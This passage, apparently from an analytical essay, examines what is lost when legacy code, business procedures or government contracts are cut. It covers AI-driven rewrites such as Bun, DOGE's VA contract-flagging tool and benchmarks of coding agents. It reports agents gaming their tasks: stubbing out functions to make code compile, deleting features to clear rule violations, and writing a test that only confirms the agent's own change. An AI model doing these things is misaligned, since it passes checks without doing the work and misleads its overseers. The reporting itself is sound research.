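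If the two programs agreed on all 70,000 orders in a week, the shop could be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 1 in 23,000 orders of the kind it had that week. It still wouldn't know whether they agree on a kind of order that comes in only at Christmas.

Anthropic moved its Messages API, the service through which customers' programs reach its Claude models, from Python to Rust. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live system often rely on quirks that its tests don't cover, so the company checked the new service against the old one. Teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. Claude had written the first version of the core in about a week, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the checking took months. The new service uses about 70% less processor time per request.

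Agents wrote the code in a week, whereas Netscape's rewrite took three years, so Spolsky's argument about lost time is now much weaker. But checking the code took months, which suggests that his argument about lost knowledge still holds.

Comparing the output of the old and new versions can help check a rewrite even when the old code has no tests. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes a simulator of underground reservoirs, written in 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 with no tests or central documentation. Mistral's engineers built a program to compare the two versions' numerical results and had agents document the code before translating it. The developer of the Ladybird browser, whom Willison (2026) quotes, required the new version of its JavaScript compiler to produce output byte-for-byte identical to the old one's. The port came to about 25,000 lines, took two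 weeks and caused no regressions.

Identical output is a strict standard for a rewrite, and sometimes the wrong one. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team replaced giflib, a library for reading images. Differential fuzzing feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to both versions and looks for differences. Google was replacing giflib because code of its kind is prone to memory errors that attackers can exploit, so the new version ought to behave differently on some inputs. Somebody still has to decide which differences come from mistakes in the old version and which come from old behavior that was there for a reason.

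The comparison also covers only the conditions that both programs run under. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) tested three programs that a model had translated into Java from COBOL, a business language from 1960. An agent kept searching for inputs that would reach untested parts of the code. On the program most like a real business system, it reached 91.9% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. The translations matched the originals in every accepted test, but both versions ran with stand-ins for the systems around them. The shop's stand-in for the warehouse responds instantly, so versions with and without the wait would match perfectly.

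### The 19 regressions in Bun

The most useful figures come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), which describes the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Claude translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, rejected gradual replacement because it would add temporary code that somebody would later have to remove. He asked for a very literal translation. For each piece, one instance of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

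Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. A full run on Linux made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new version when everything passed. He had reason to be careful, because Claude had earlier taken an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace troublesome functions with empty ones.

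Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion. Rust leaves that kind of assertion out of finished programs, so the file never reached the list, and live page updates broke in some projects. In another, the old code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain texts, but the new code crashed on it. In a third, Claude left a temporary limit in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit.

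That is about one regression for every 28,000 lines. The true rate is probably higher, because Sumner was writing less than two months after the merge and could count only the regressions found by then. The translation was also meant to change as little as possible, and it had far better tests than most programs have. A team that rewrote Bun from a description of its features would presumably have caused many more regressions.

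The rewrite also fixed bugs. Sumner counts 128 in the last Zig version that no longer occur, including one that wasted about 3 megabytes of memory each time Bun built a project. Some of those fixes came from work after the translation, so comparing the two totals does not fairly measure the translation itself. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) is more critical, citing 13,365 unsafe blocks in the new code, where the programmer takes over some of the memory checking that Rust would normally do. Sumner replies that these blocks hold about 4% of the code, that most are one line long, and that the old version had no such checking.

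An agent given a looser request can remove a whole safeguard. The creator of the Ruby on Rails framework had an agent rewrite Campfire, a chat program, in several languages without reading the code himself. Sarnacki (2026), in *I'm sorry, but you still have to think*, found that the Rust version had dropped the CSRF token, a secret value that stops other websites from sending requests in a logged-in user's name. Removing the token made pages easier to store and reuse. Browsers now have other defences against this attack, so the change may not have made Campfire unsafe. But the Elixir version stayed much closer to the original, and Sarnacki calls many of the agent's answers "a coin flip" when a prompt leaves such questions open.

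### Company migrations and government COBOL

Much of the migration work at large companies is less drastic than a rewrite, because engineers make one kind of change in thousands of places and leave the rest of the system alone. Tools with fixed rules could do a lot of this even before language models. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) cites one, PolyglotPiranha, that deleted 210,000 lines of dead code at a company. Bloomberg's own method combines fixed rules, a language model, and records of what its programs have done in production. Such records could reveal a late cancellation that no test includes.

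Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, report on 39 migrations in which a model generated about three quarters of the 595 submitted changes. The three developers who did the work estimated that it took half as long as before. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, also report large time savings, but describe their article as an experience report without a comparison group. The main result in both papers is time saved, which doesn't show how much behaviour the changes preserved.

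COBOL programs are a harder case, because many are decades old and the people who wrote them have retired. In *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, Smith (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models pass most of its COBOL tests, but considers translation only half of the job. The other half is preserving the business rules, arithmetic precision and production behaviour. For example, COBOL normally stores money as exact decimals, while Java's ordinary fractional numbers can't represent ten cents exactly. A translation that overlooks this will run without errors but occasionally be a cent out.

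In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, was reportedly planning to rewrite the US Social Security Administration's software within months. The agency has said it has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025). That is over 100 times the size of Bun. Slashdot's *DOGE To Rewrite SSA Codebase In 'Months'* cites experts who warned that the deadline could obstruct payments to more than 65 million people. The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* excerpts an article in which former and current government technologists argued that DOGE wanted to start over because it did not understand the system and did not want to.

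The plan seems not to have been carried out. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and there is no public sign that the agency has replaced its COBOL, so the episode is not evidence of what a hurried rewrite would have broken. But it may have made a later rewrite harder. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that the agency lost more than 7,500 workers in the administration's first year. Probably few of them were programmers, but the staff who handle claims also know why some of the rules exist.

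### How often rewrites fail

People who argue against rewrites often quote the Standish Group, a research firm that has published failure rates for software projects since 1994. Its first report classed 16% of projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as cancelled. To count as successful, a project had to finish on time and on budget with every feature in the original plan.

Under this definition, a project's rating depends as much on the forecast as on the work. A project forecast at $1 million that costs $1.01 million is "challenged", but the same work would count as a success if it were forecast at $3 million and cost $2.9 million. In 2010, Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef applied the definitions to real forecasts and found that organizations could score well by routinely overestimating. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold had earlier questioned Standish's average cost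 overrun of 189%, because other surveys found about 30% and Standish had not explained how it chose its projects.

The figures also cover software projects of every kind, and they don't measure whether the new system still does what the old one did, which matters most for unexplained constraints. The Campfire rewrite could count as a success under Standish's definition if nobody had listed the CSRF token as a feature.

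The individual cases can't show how often rewrites fail either. The public heard about TSB because nearly two million people couldn't get into their accounts. Most of the detailed successes come from companies that sell the agents involved, including Anthropic, GitHub and Mistral, and a company that quietly abandoned a port would have little reason to write about it. Nearly all the successful teams closely checked the new system against the old one's behaviour or tests. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody knows how many failed teams did the same.

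Selective reporting matters less for evidence from within a single project. Even if Bun's rewrite is famous because it went well, the 19 regressions still got past its tests and reviewers. Most old systems have weaker tests, so rewriting one would probably introduce more regressions, and its owners would take longer to find them.

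## What happened when organizations cut procedures they judged redundant

In the 1990s, many companies rewrote their procedures under the name of business process reengineering, which means deciding what a process should achieve and redesigning it from scratch. A team that rewrites a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs. Running two versions of a department is rarely practical, so a company that drops a useful step may not find out for years.

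Hammer, a consultant who had taught computer science at MIT, wrote the movement's founding article, *Reengineering Work* (1990). He complained that companies had spent heavily on computers and got little for it because they used them to speed up procedures devised for paper. Some of these procedures dated from the 1950s. Others were never designed, and existed because somebody had once improvised and everyone afterwards did the same. Hammer wanted managers to "obliterate" such procedures and start over. He thought this couldn't be done in small, cautious steps, which rules out reversible trials.

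### Ford stops asking for invoices

In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in its North American accounts payable department, which pays suppliers. Managers expected new computers to reduce that to about 400. Then they looked at Mazda, whose department had five people. After allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as big as it should be.

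The old procedure relied on three documents. The purchasing department sent accounts payable a copy of each order, the receiving staff sent a record of what had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk compared 14 items of data across the three and paid the supplier if they agreed. Accounts payable spent most of its time on mismatches, which a clerk had to investigate before paying.

Ford then asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Under the new procedure, a buyer enters each order in a database. When a delivery arrives, a clerk at the dock looks for a matching order and sends the goods back if there isn't one. Otherwise the clerk accepts the goods and records their arrival. The computer checks that the part number, unit of measure and supplier code match the order, then prepares the payment. Where Ford introduced this procedure, it cut staff by 75%, and Hammer reports that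 the company's financial records became more accurate.

Ford gave up the supplier's own statement of what Ford owed, which had served as a control. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 brackets at $2 each but types $20 by mistake. Under the old procedure, the invoice would show $2,000 and the order $20,000, and a clerk would presumably notice the difference. Under the new one, Ford pays $20,000 unless the buyer spots the mistake or the supplier reports it.

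Ford replaced the invoice with other controls. Clerks at the dock turned away goods that nobody had ordered, and buyers became responsible for entering orders correctly. Paying for deliveries instead of invoices should also make it impossible for a supplier to be paid twice by billing twice, which could happen in the firm where a second manager quietly threw away duplicate invoices.

Hammer gives no figures for wrong payments before or after the change, so it is unclear whether the new controls caught as many errors as the old ones. Still, Ford's managers analysed the old system before they replaced it, and they kept the protection against paying for goods that Ford had not ordered or received. In a shorter version of the story, published in the magazine strategy+business, Ford simply cut an invoice process that it had never questioned. Anyone who copied that version would drop the invoices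 without adding the check at the dock.

Many of Ford's suppliers based their own accounts on the invoices. At least one kept printing invoices for Ford, compared them with the payments it received, and threw them away without sending them.

Hammer's method was more careful than his language. He wanted a team to study a process until it understood what the process was for, including "the purpose of having form 73B in the first place". If a manager had to sign every purchase request, the team should ask whether the signature was a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500. This was consistent with Chesterton's principle. But *Multiple personalities* (Pruijt, 1998) quotes Hammer describing reengineering in 1994 as "taking an axe and a machine gun to your existing organization". Strassmann's *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering* quotes him as saying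 that it "means forgetting how work was done", which would prevent a team from finding out what form 73B was for.

### How often reengineering failed

Reengineering spread quickly. Balachandran, of Northwestern University's business school, cites a 1994 survey by CSC Index in which 69% of US companies had a reengineering project, and a 1996 survey by Louis Harris in which 60% had started a formal one in the previous two years. CSC Index sold reengineering consulting, so it had an interest in making the idea look popular.

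The best-known figure for reengineering's results is that 70% of projects failed. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes a different approach to management, writes that studies "established" that 70% or more failed or made things worse. Pruijt notes that Hammer and his co-author James Champy gave a similar estimate, 50% to 70%, in the movement's main book, *Reengineering the Corporation*. They called their estimate unscientific, and by failure they meant that a company did not get the dramatic results it had intended. A company that hoped to halve its costs but cut them by only a fifth would count as a failure.

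Hall, Rosenthal and Wade (1993) had better evidence for their conclusions in *How to Make Reengineering Really Work*. They looked at projects in more than 100 companies and analysed 20 in detail. Many projects had improved the targeted process, sometimes greatly, but had little effect on the business unit's overall results. Hall and colleagues blame a lack of breadth and depth. If a process accounts for 4% of a unit's costs, halving its cost saves the unit only 2%. Other projects redrew the steps but left the company's basic way of working unchanged.

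Thomas Davenport, who had helped to launch reengineering, turned against what it had become in "The Fad That Forgot People", a 1995 essay in the magazine Fast Company. He cited further findings from CSC Index's survey, in which 67% of 99 completed projects had produced mediocre, marginal or failed results, and 73% of companies said they were using reengineering to eliminate an average of 21% of jobs. Davenport argued that companies had treated their employees as interchangeable parts. He had already warned about reengineering in a 1993 article on CNN Money, saying "you can't use it on everything". According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, Hammer later admitted that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

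Like the Standish Group's figures for software projects, these figures are mostly about money and ambition. A project could count as a success by any of them even if it removed a check that the company would badly need five years later, and a project that failed might not have removed any useful safeguards.

Pruijt does describe one company that lost something useful. United Parcel Service (UPS) sped up its deliveries and supervised its drivers more closely, then discovered that customers cared less about getting a parcel promptly at 10:30 than about talking to the driver about what else UPS could do for them. The drivers' spare minutes had been the company's main form of advertising. UPS hired more drivers, gave them more time with customers and reduced the supervision. Pruijt takes this account from another paper and gives no figures, but the case closely resembles the pause that caught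 late cancellations by luck, because the drivers' spare minutes would appear on a timetable only as waste.

Hammer's other main example shows how long such a loss could stay hidden. At the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, an application for a policy could go through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, each of whom had a chance to notice a problem. The company gave the whole job to one case manager with a computer, and an application then usually took 2 to 5 days instead of 5 to 25. Hammer doesn't report whether case managers accepted more bad risks, and in 1990 it was probably too early to tell, because a life insurer learns about many of its bad risks only when customers die sooner than expected. Regulators took over the company in 1991 after it lost heavily on property investments. The case managers didn't cause those losses, but because of the collapse, the company's later results can't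 show whether the new procedure was safe.

### Why a useful procedure can look useless

A procedure that prevents problems leaves little evidence that it worked. A firm's records show how many days each approval took and who signed, but not the false claim that a clerk decided not to submit because a second manager would see it. If the second manager has refused nothing in two years, the signature may be useless, or it may be deterring every false claim.

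Going without the signature for a while may not show whether it is needed, either. The time saved would be obvious within a month, but a short trial can miss a rare fraud as easily as it can miss the shop's duplicate orders.

The people who carry out a procedure often know things about it that no one has written down, and they may lose their jobs when a company redesigns it. The Lean Enterprise Institute reports that large US firms announced about 600,000 layoffs in 1993, and that 18 of the 25 biggest rounds were at companies pursuing reengineering. Ford's clerks had spent most of their time on mismatched documents, so they presumably knew which suppliers tended to bill for the wrong amount. That knowledge mattered less once Ford had no invoices, but a company that copied Ford's staff cuts and kept its invoices would have lost knowledge it still badly needed.

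A program's odd lines remain in the code after the programmer leaves, but a procedure may exist only as a habit. Hammer points out that nobody had ever recorded Ford's most important rule, which was to pay when it received the invoice. The second manager's habit of throwing away duplicates was also unrecorded.

### Rules that serve no purpose

However, many procedures really are useless, and Hammer gave good examples. The regional offices of one insurance company regularly sent reports to the head office, which filed them and never used them. Another office sent foreign accounts to the corner desk because a French speaker had sat there 20 years earlier. An electronics company adopted its inventory procedures when its inventory was worth $200 million and cost $5 million a year to manage. It was still using them when the inventory was worth $20 million and cost $10 million a year to manage,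 an increase from 2.5% of the inventory's value to 50%.

In each case, the reason for the procedure had lapsed, and somebody could have learned this without removing anything. The regional offices, for instance, only had to ask the head office whether anyone read the reports.

Researchers in public administration study such rules as red tape. Barry Bozeman, who proposed an influential theory of red tape in 1993, defined it as rules that stay in force and are a burden to follow but do not advance their intended legitimate purpose. Some such rules are bad from the start, and others become bad as circumstances change. By this definition, the shop's two-second wait would be red tape if the shop had already replaced its old warehouse system, but not if that system were still running.

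Much of this research measures red tape by asking managers how much of it they face, often on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers are good evidence that people find many rules burdensome, but weaker evidence that the rules serve no purpose, because a manager who doesn't know what a rule is for may well call it red tape even if it works. Herbert Kaufman wrote in his 1977 book on the subject that one person's red tape "may be another's treasured procedural safeguard". Neither the surveys nor Hammer's examples show what share of unexplained procedures an organization could safely drop.

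### Contracts marked "munchable"

Since 2025 the US government has used AI to help choose what to cut. The best-documented case is the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for military veterans. It had roughly 90,000 contracts with private companies. Many of these contracts paid for inspections, tests and other safeguards, so cancelling one could remove a constraint even though a contract isn't itself a procedure.

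The contract cuts began without AI, when an executive order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog post about a later audit, describes how VA officials received a list of 1,049 contracts and parts of contracts on 21 February and had less than 11 hours to review them. Some offices did not finish and were ordered to go ahead with the terminations anyway.

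The department's acting head of health care, Steven Lieberman, then took two hours to point out more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, according to The Spokesman-Review. A contracting official halted all terminations the next morning. Good Morning America's *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* reports that the VA withdrew some of its stop-work orders within days of sending them. In this case, people inside the organization could quickly provide information that could prevent serious mistakes.

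The Department of Veterans Affairs later announced 585 contract cancellations. It said that its own experts could stop any cancellation they thought would harm veterans, and that it had found several contracts paying for the same service. Removing a duplicate is about as safe as a cut can be, as long as someone has checked that both contracts cover the same work.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE in March and wrote his tool the day after he started. The news organization ProPublica later obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025. DOGE's reported plan to rewrite the Social Security Administration's software showed a similar impatience with old systems.

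The tool gave the first 10,000 characters of each contract to an older OpenAI model twice. Those few pages usually contain little more than a summary. In the first pass, the model extracted facts such as the contract's number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves. They did not explain how a hospital depends on its suppliers or which contracts the law required. The model also couldn't tell from a few pages whether the VA had anyone available to take over the work. Lavingia acknowledged that the VA couldn't hire people to do it because of a hiring freeze.

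The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, over 500 of them on the grounds that staff could do the work. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

One flagged contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The contract called the lifts "critical safety devices" and required regular inspection, but the model marked every field of information about it "not found". The model then flagged the contract because it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The Python developer who proposed removing old encryption code had also reasoned from a missing record, but he had searched for one, whereas the reason for maintaining the lifts was in the contract.

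In other cases the model correctly identified a contract's purpose but gave it too little weight. ProPublica found that the model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. The model also described another contract as essential to accurate medical records and billing, then flagged it as a "soft service". Many hospital safeguards protect patients indirectly, so an instruction to spare only direct care puts those safeguards at particular risk.

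Feedback made the tool flag more contracts, because the only corrections in its instructions addressed cases where an earlier version had flagged too few. A missed saving is easy to notice on a list of contracts, but somebody would have had to ask a hospital to learn that the tool had flagged something the hospital needed.

Lavingia said that he passed the list to VA employees and that people reviewed every contract before ending it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", he told ProPublica. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees described having only a few hours to defend some contracts earlier that year, and one email from before the tool existed limited each justification to 255 characters. The deadline may have been a bigger problem than the character limit. The passage in the ceiling-lift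 contract on why the lifts need maintenance is only 190 characters long, but an official would first have to find it.

Many employees also couldn't see who made the final decisions, so they didn't know whom to warn. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. Officials might have cancelled the same contracts without the tool.

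### What the auditors counted

In a June 2025 letter from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the department's contract terminations and suggested looking at the effects on patient safety and the use of AI. The inspector general reviewed 2,210 contracts and parts of contracts and reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion (Mordowanec 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had originally reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

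Much of the difference came from bad records. Bureaucracy Times reports that the VA valued one $74 million contract at more than $21 billion. In July 2025 the VA told Congress that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts, but the true number was 366. Most of the rest had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. An organization that doesn't know which contracts it has terminated will also have trouble telling whether terminating them did harm.

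The VA later reinstated 17 of the 366 contracts, or just under 5%, so it was too cautious by Musk's 10% rule of thumb. However, reinstatements give at best a minimum for the number of mistakes, because a contract is reinstated only if somebody misses it, finds out who can restore it and persuades them to. The count also leaves out mistakes whose effects take years to appear.

*VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that a list of canceled contracts included a contract to test a hospital for legionella, bacteria that grow in water systems and can cause a deadly pneumonia. A hospital that stopped testing would probably have no outbreak in the following year, and its records would look the same as before. The VA's lists contained so many errors that the hospital may have kept its testing, and the VA said it canceled contracts only when it no longer needed them or had another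 way to provide the service.

Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the inspector general found the VA had generally followed the rules for terminating contracts, despite the rush. Ending the contracts was also cheap. Of 267 terminated contracts that reached a settlement, 150 cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total. These findings concern money and procedure, and an official can follow every rule while ending a contract that a hospital turns out to need.

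Audits of other departments have also concentrated on savings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined contract terminations at the Department of Homeland Security in *DHS Contracts* (2026). According to the report's title, the reported savings "Will Not Fully Materialize". FedScoop (2026) describes a contract to which the department had allocated nearly $167 million. The department terminated part of it, then spent more than $48 million on work that continued. The department may have always meant to keep some of that work, so the spending doesn't prove that the cut was a mistake.

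The VA has since lost some of the people who might notice a harmful cut. U.S. Medicine reports that leaders of several VA contracting organizations told the GAO about key gaps after the 2025 staff reductions, which led some offices to scale back part of their work.

### A tool for repealing regulations

DOGE also built an AI tool to find federal regulations to repeal. According to documents the Washington Post obtained in July 2025, the plan was to examine about 200,000 regulations, identify those that no statute required, and eliminate half of the total by January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in less than two weeks. An employee there told the paper that the tool sometimes misread the law.

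Even a perfect reading of the statutes would show only whether Congress requires a regulation. Agencies also adopt rules that no statute specifically demands, for example after an accident or a series of frauds. They normally explain why in a preamble published with the new rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules now in force, leaves the preamble out. A tool that compared only the Code with the statutes would therefore miss the recorded reasons for many rules, even though those reasons are public and easy to find.

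An agency that repeals a rule usually has to give reasons. In 1981 the US traffic safety regulator dropped a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court ruled against the regulator in 1983. The regulator had explained its doubts about the belts but had not considered requiring airbags alone.

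## How coding agents decide what to delete in controlled tests

Researchers who test coding agents can list in advance which code an agent should delete. They either put obsolete code into a program themselves or pick code that its developers later deleted, then see whether the agent removes that code and leaves the rest alone. The auditors who counted the Department of Veterans Affairs' cancelled contracts couldn't say how many cancellations were mistakes, because nobody had a reliable list of what the hospitals needed.

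### Old code put back into 34 projects

The most direct test is *RepoClean*, the benchmark of 200 cleanup tasks on which all seven models caused regressions. The researchers compared the newest version of a popular Python project with older versions to find code that developers had deleted without replacing. They put that code back into the newest version, which still contained everything it needed to work. They kept the result as a task only if the old code made at least one previously passing test file fail. The correct answer is to delete the inserted code, which averages 257 lines across 16 files. They told each agent that remnants of an older version were back in the code, but not where, and gave it an hour to remove them.

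The benchmark scores each attempt in three ways. A task counts as resolved if every test file passes afterwards. Recovery is the share of the broken test files that the agent got working again, but it drops to zero if the agent broke any file that had been passing. Deletion coverage is a simple fraction that ignores blank lines:

coverage = (inserted lines that the agent deleted) / (all inserted lines)

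Suppose the researchers inserted 200 lines, which broke 40 test files and left 30 passing. An agent that deletes 150 of those lines and repairs 30 of the broken files has 75% coverage and 75% recovery, and the task is unresolved. If the agent also deletes a needed function and breaks one of the passing files, its recovery falls to zero. Its coverage stays at 75% because coverage doesn't count mistaken deletions.

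GPT-6 Astra resolved the most tasks, 23%, with average coverage of 76.2% and recovery of 73.2%. The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, resolved 1%. Resolving a task is a strict standard, since one leftover function can keep a test file failing. But unfinished deletion doesn't explain all the failures, since the agent had deleted at least 90% of the obsolete lines in about one in eight unresolved attempts. Several models often ran out of time, but GPT-6 Astra submitted all 154 of its failed attempts within the one-hour limit.

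In 87 of the tasks, the old code had already broken every test file, so agents could not cause regressions. The seven models made 791 attempts at the other 113 tasks, and 115 of those attempts, or about one in seven, caused regressions. In 72 of those 115, the agent also fixed at least one broken test file, so anyone who looked only at the repairs would have seen progress.

In one of these regressions, the model Kimi K3 deleted an interface that the current version of the explainshell project still needed. Kimi then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone. The test passed, but it could confirm only that Kimi had made the change it intended. One of the project's own tests failed because it tried to use the interface. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the opposite mistake in another project, Jedi. It kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and wrote a new one for restoring it,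 whereas the developers had removed the old method.

Agents had little information beyond the code itself. The researchers replaced each project's version history with a single commit so that no agent could look up the answer, which also removed every recorded reason for the code. They hid all the test files used for scoring and cut off internet access. An agent at work can usually read commit messages and run the tests, so these scores may well understate what the same models could do in a real project. But the tasks were easier than real cleanup in one way, because every set of old code was breaking something. Much dead code causes no trouble for years, as was the case with Power Peg at Knight Capital.

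### Repairs that leave the old code in place

How much an agent deleted depended heavily on the request. On 40 of the RepoClean tasks, the researchers replaced the cleanup instructions with a general request to find out why the program wasn't working and fix it. Coverage (the share of obsolete lines deleted) fell by 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points across three models, while recovery (the share of tests the agents got working) changed by less than 7 points for each. GPT-6.1 Sol deleted 69.5% of the obsolete lines when asked to clean up and 37.2% when asked to fix the program, but it resolved 15% of the tasks either way.

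In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents write when they don't delete. They used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues that the projects' own developers had fixed. On the 197 tasks that five models from 2025 all solved, the models kept an average of 28% to 35% of the lines that the developers had deleted in each task. More than 92% of those lines were in files the models had edited, so the models had mostly found the right file. In 29% of all the fixes that passed the tests, the model had kept the logic the developers removed and added a condition to bypass it. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this "Guard-and-Go". In the shop, an agent would be doing this if it answered a complaint about slow gift-card payments by skipping the two-second wait for gift cards and keeping it for everything else.

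Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks in which the developers had deleted a lot of code and added a check that fails if a particular piece of the old code is still there. The success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. That drop measures how often otherwise successful fixes kept code the developers had deleted, which gives some support to the complaint that agents preserve code nobody wants. But the issues didn't ask for any deletion, and a fix that keeps the old code can be valid. The developers may have known that nobody relied on that code, and an agent without that information has some reason to keep it.

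In CanItDelete, Ebrahimi and colleagues' own benchmark, an agent gets a complete file and a short, explicit instruction to remove something. The correct edit consists only of deletions. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the 200 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 74% and the weakest model on 18%. The researchers chose the hardest examples they could find, each requiring deletions in at least three places, so agents presumably do better on ordinary requests.

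Newer models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were changes they shouldn't have made. GPT-4.1 left some of the unwanted code in place in 114 tasks, and in another 14 it removed all of that code but also made a change it shouldn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol did the first in 20 tasks and the second in 32. Even when Ebrahimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to delete, its success rate rose only to 80.5%, because it still deleted or added code elsewhere. With the same help, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 97.7% on the 173 tasks where it had usable results.

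Ebrahimi and colleagues added examples of deletion to a small model's training data. These examples made up 0.7% of the total. The model's success rate on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, but the share of tasks in which it deleted too much also rose, from 10.6% to 16.8%.

In CanItDelete, someone has already decided what should be deleted, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out that decision, not whether it could have made the decision itself.

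### Deleting the feature along with the fault

Deletion can also be the quickest way to satisfy a rule. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) used 30 pull requests to add small features to copies of ten open-source projects. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 deliberate violations of the projects' rules, such as a data-storage module that depended on a module for serving web pages, or a new command without the required test. The other five were correct. Each of three Claude models, running in Claude Code, worked on every pull request five times, with an instruction to review it and fix any problems it introduced. Each model had 125 runs on the faulty pull requests.

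Working alone, the models nearly always repaired faults that were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. They did much worse on rules about how a project is organized, which aren't visible in the code. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model, eliminated the violations in 80% of its runs, but in 44 of the 125 runs it did this by removing the new feature, typically by deleting the file that contained it. A measure based only on whether the violation was gone would have counted those runs as successes.

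Wynter also ran the models with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial program that checks code against a project's rules. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code to write. CodeAssure also has a deletion check that alerts the agent if it has removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the runs with this check turned off. In the table, a repair counts only if the code compiles and keeps its feature.

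| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, working alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| Repaired, with findings but no deletion check | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| Repaired, with findings and deletion check | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| Features removed, working alone | 13 of 125 | 31 of 125 | 44 of 125 |
| Features removed, with findings but no deletion check | 19 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 17 of 125 |
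| Features removed, with findings and deletion check | 7 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The models could usually repair a violation once they knew the rule and where the code broke it, but this knowledge did much less to stop them from deleting features. Without the deletion check, Sonnet removed features almost as often as it had when working alone, and Haiku removed them more often than it had alone. The check clearly raised the repair rate for Sonnet and Haiku, but Fable's 8-point gain could be due to chance.

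The deletion check looks for missing or emptied files, so it can't detect smaller removals inside a file. In 21 of the Python runs that at first counted as repaired, the agent had deleted a validator, code that checks data before a program accepts it. The validator depended on a part of the program that the project's rules didn't allow it to use. Deleting the validator satisfied the rule but left the data unchecked. The agents should have moved it to a place where the dependency was allowed.

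Findings can also make an agent stop too soon. In one pull request, four calls to a function had become invalid, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. Haiku fixed the problem in all five runs when it worked alone, but when it was given the finding, it corrected only the reported call in four of five runs.

Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, so it has an interest in showing both that findings help and that agents delete too much without a deletion check. Wynter wrote the violations and the scoring rules before running any agent and published the outcome of every run, but outsiders can see the agents' changes only under a confidentiality agreement. The repair rates with findings are close to a best case, because CodeAssure had each project's rules in advance, including rules for the kinds of violations Wynter planted, and it detected all 31 violations at least in part. Nine free tools without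 those rules detected 8. The agents also had no compiler and couldn't run tests. An agent that can't check a rewrite may be more likely to delete code instead, so agents with ordinary tools might remove fewer features.

### Edits that nobody needed

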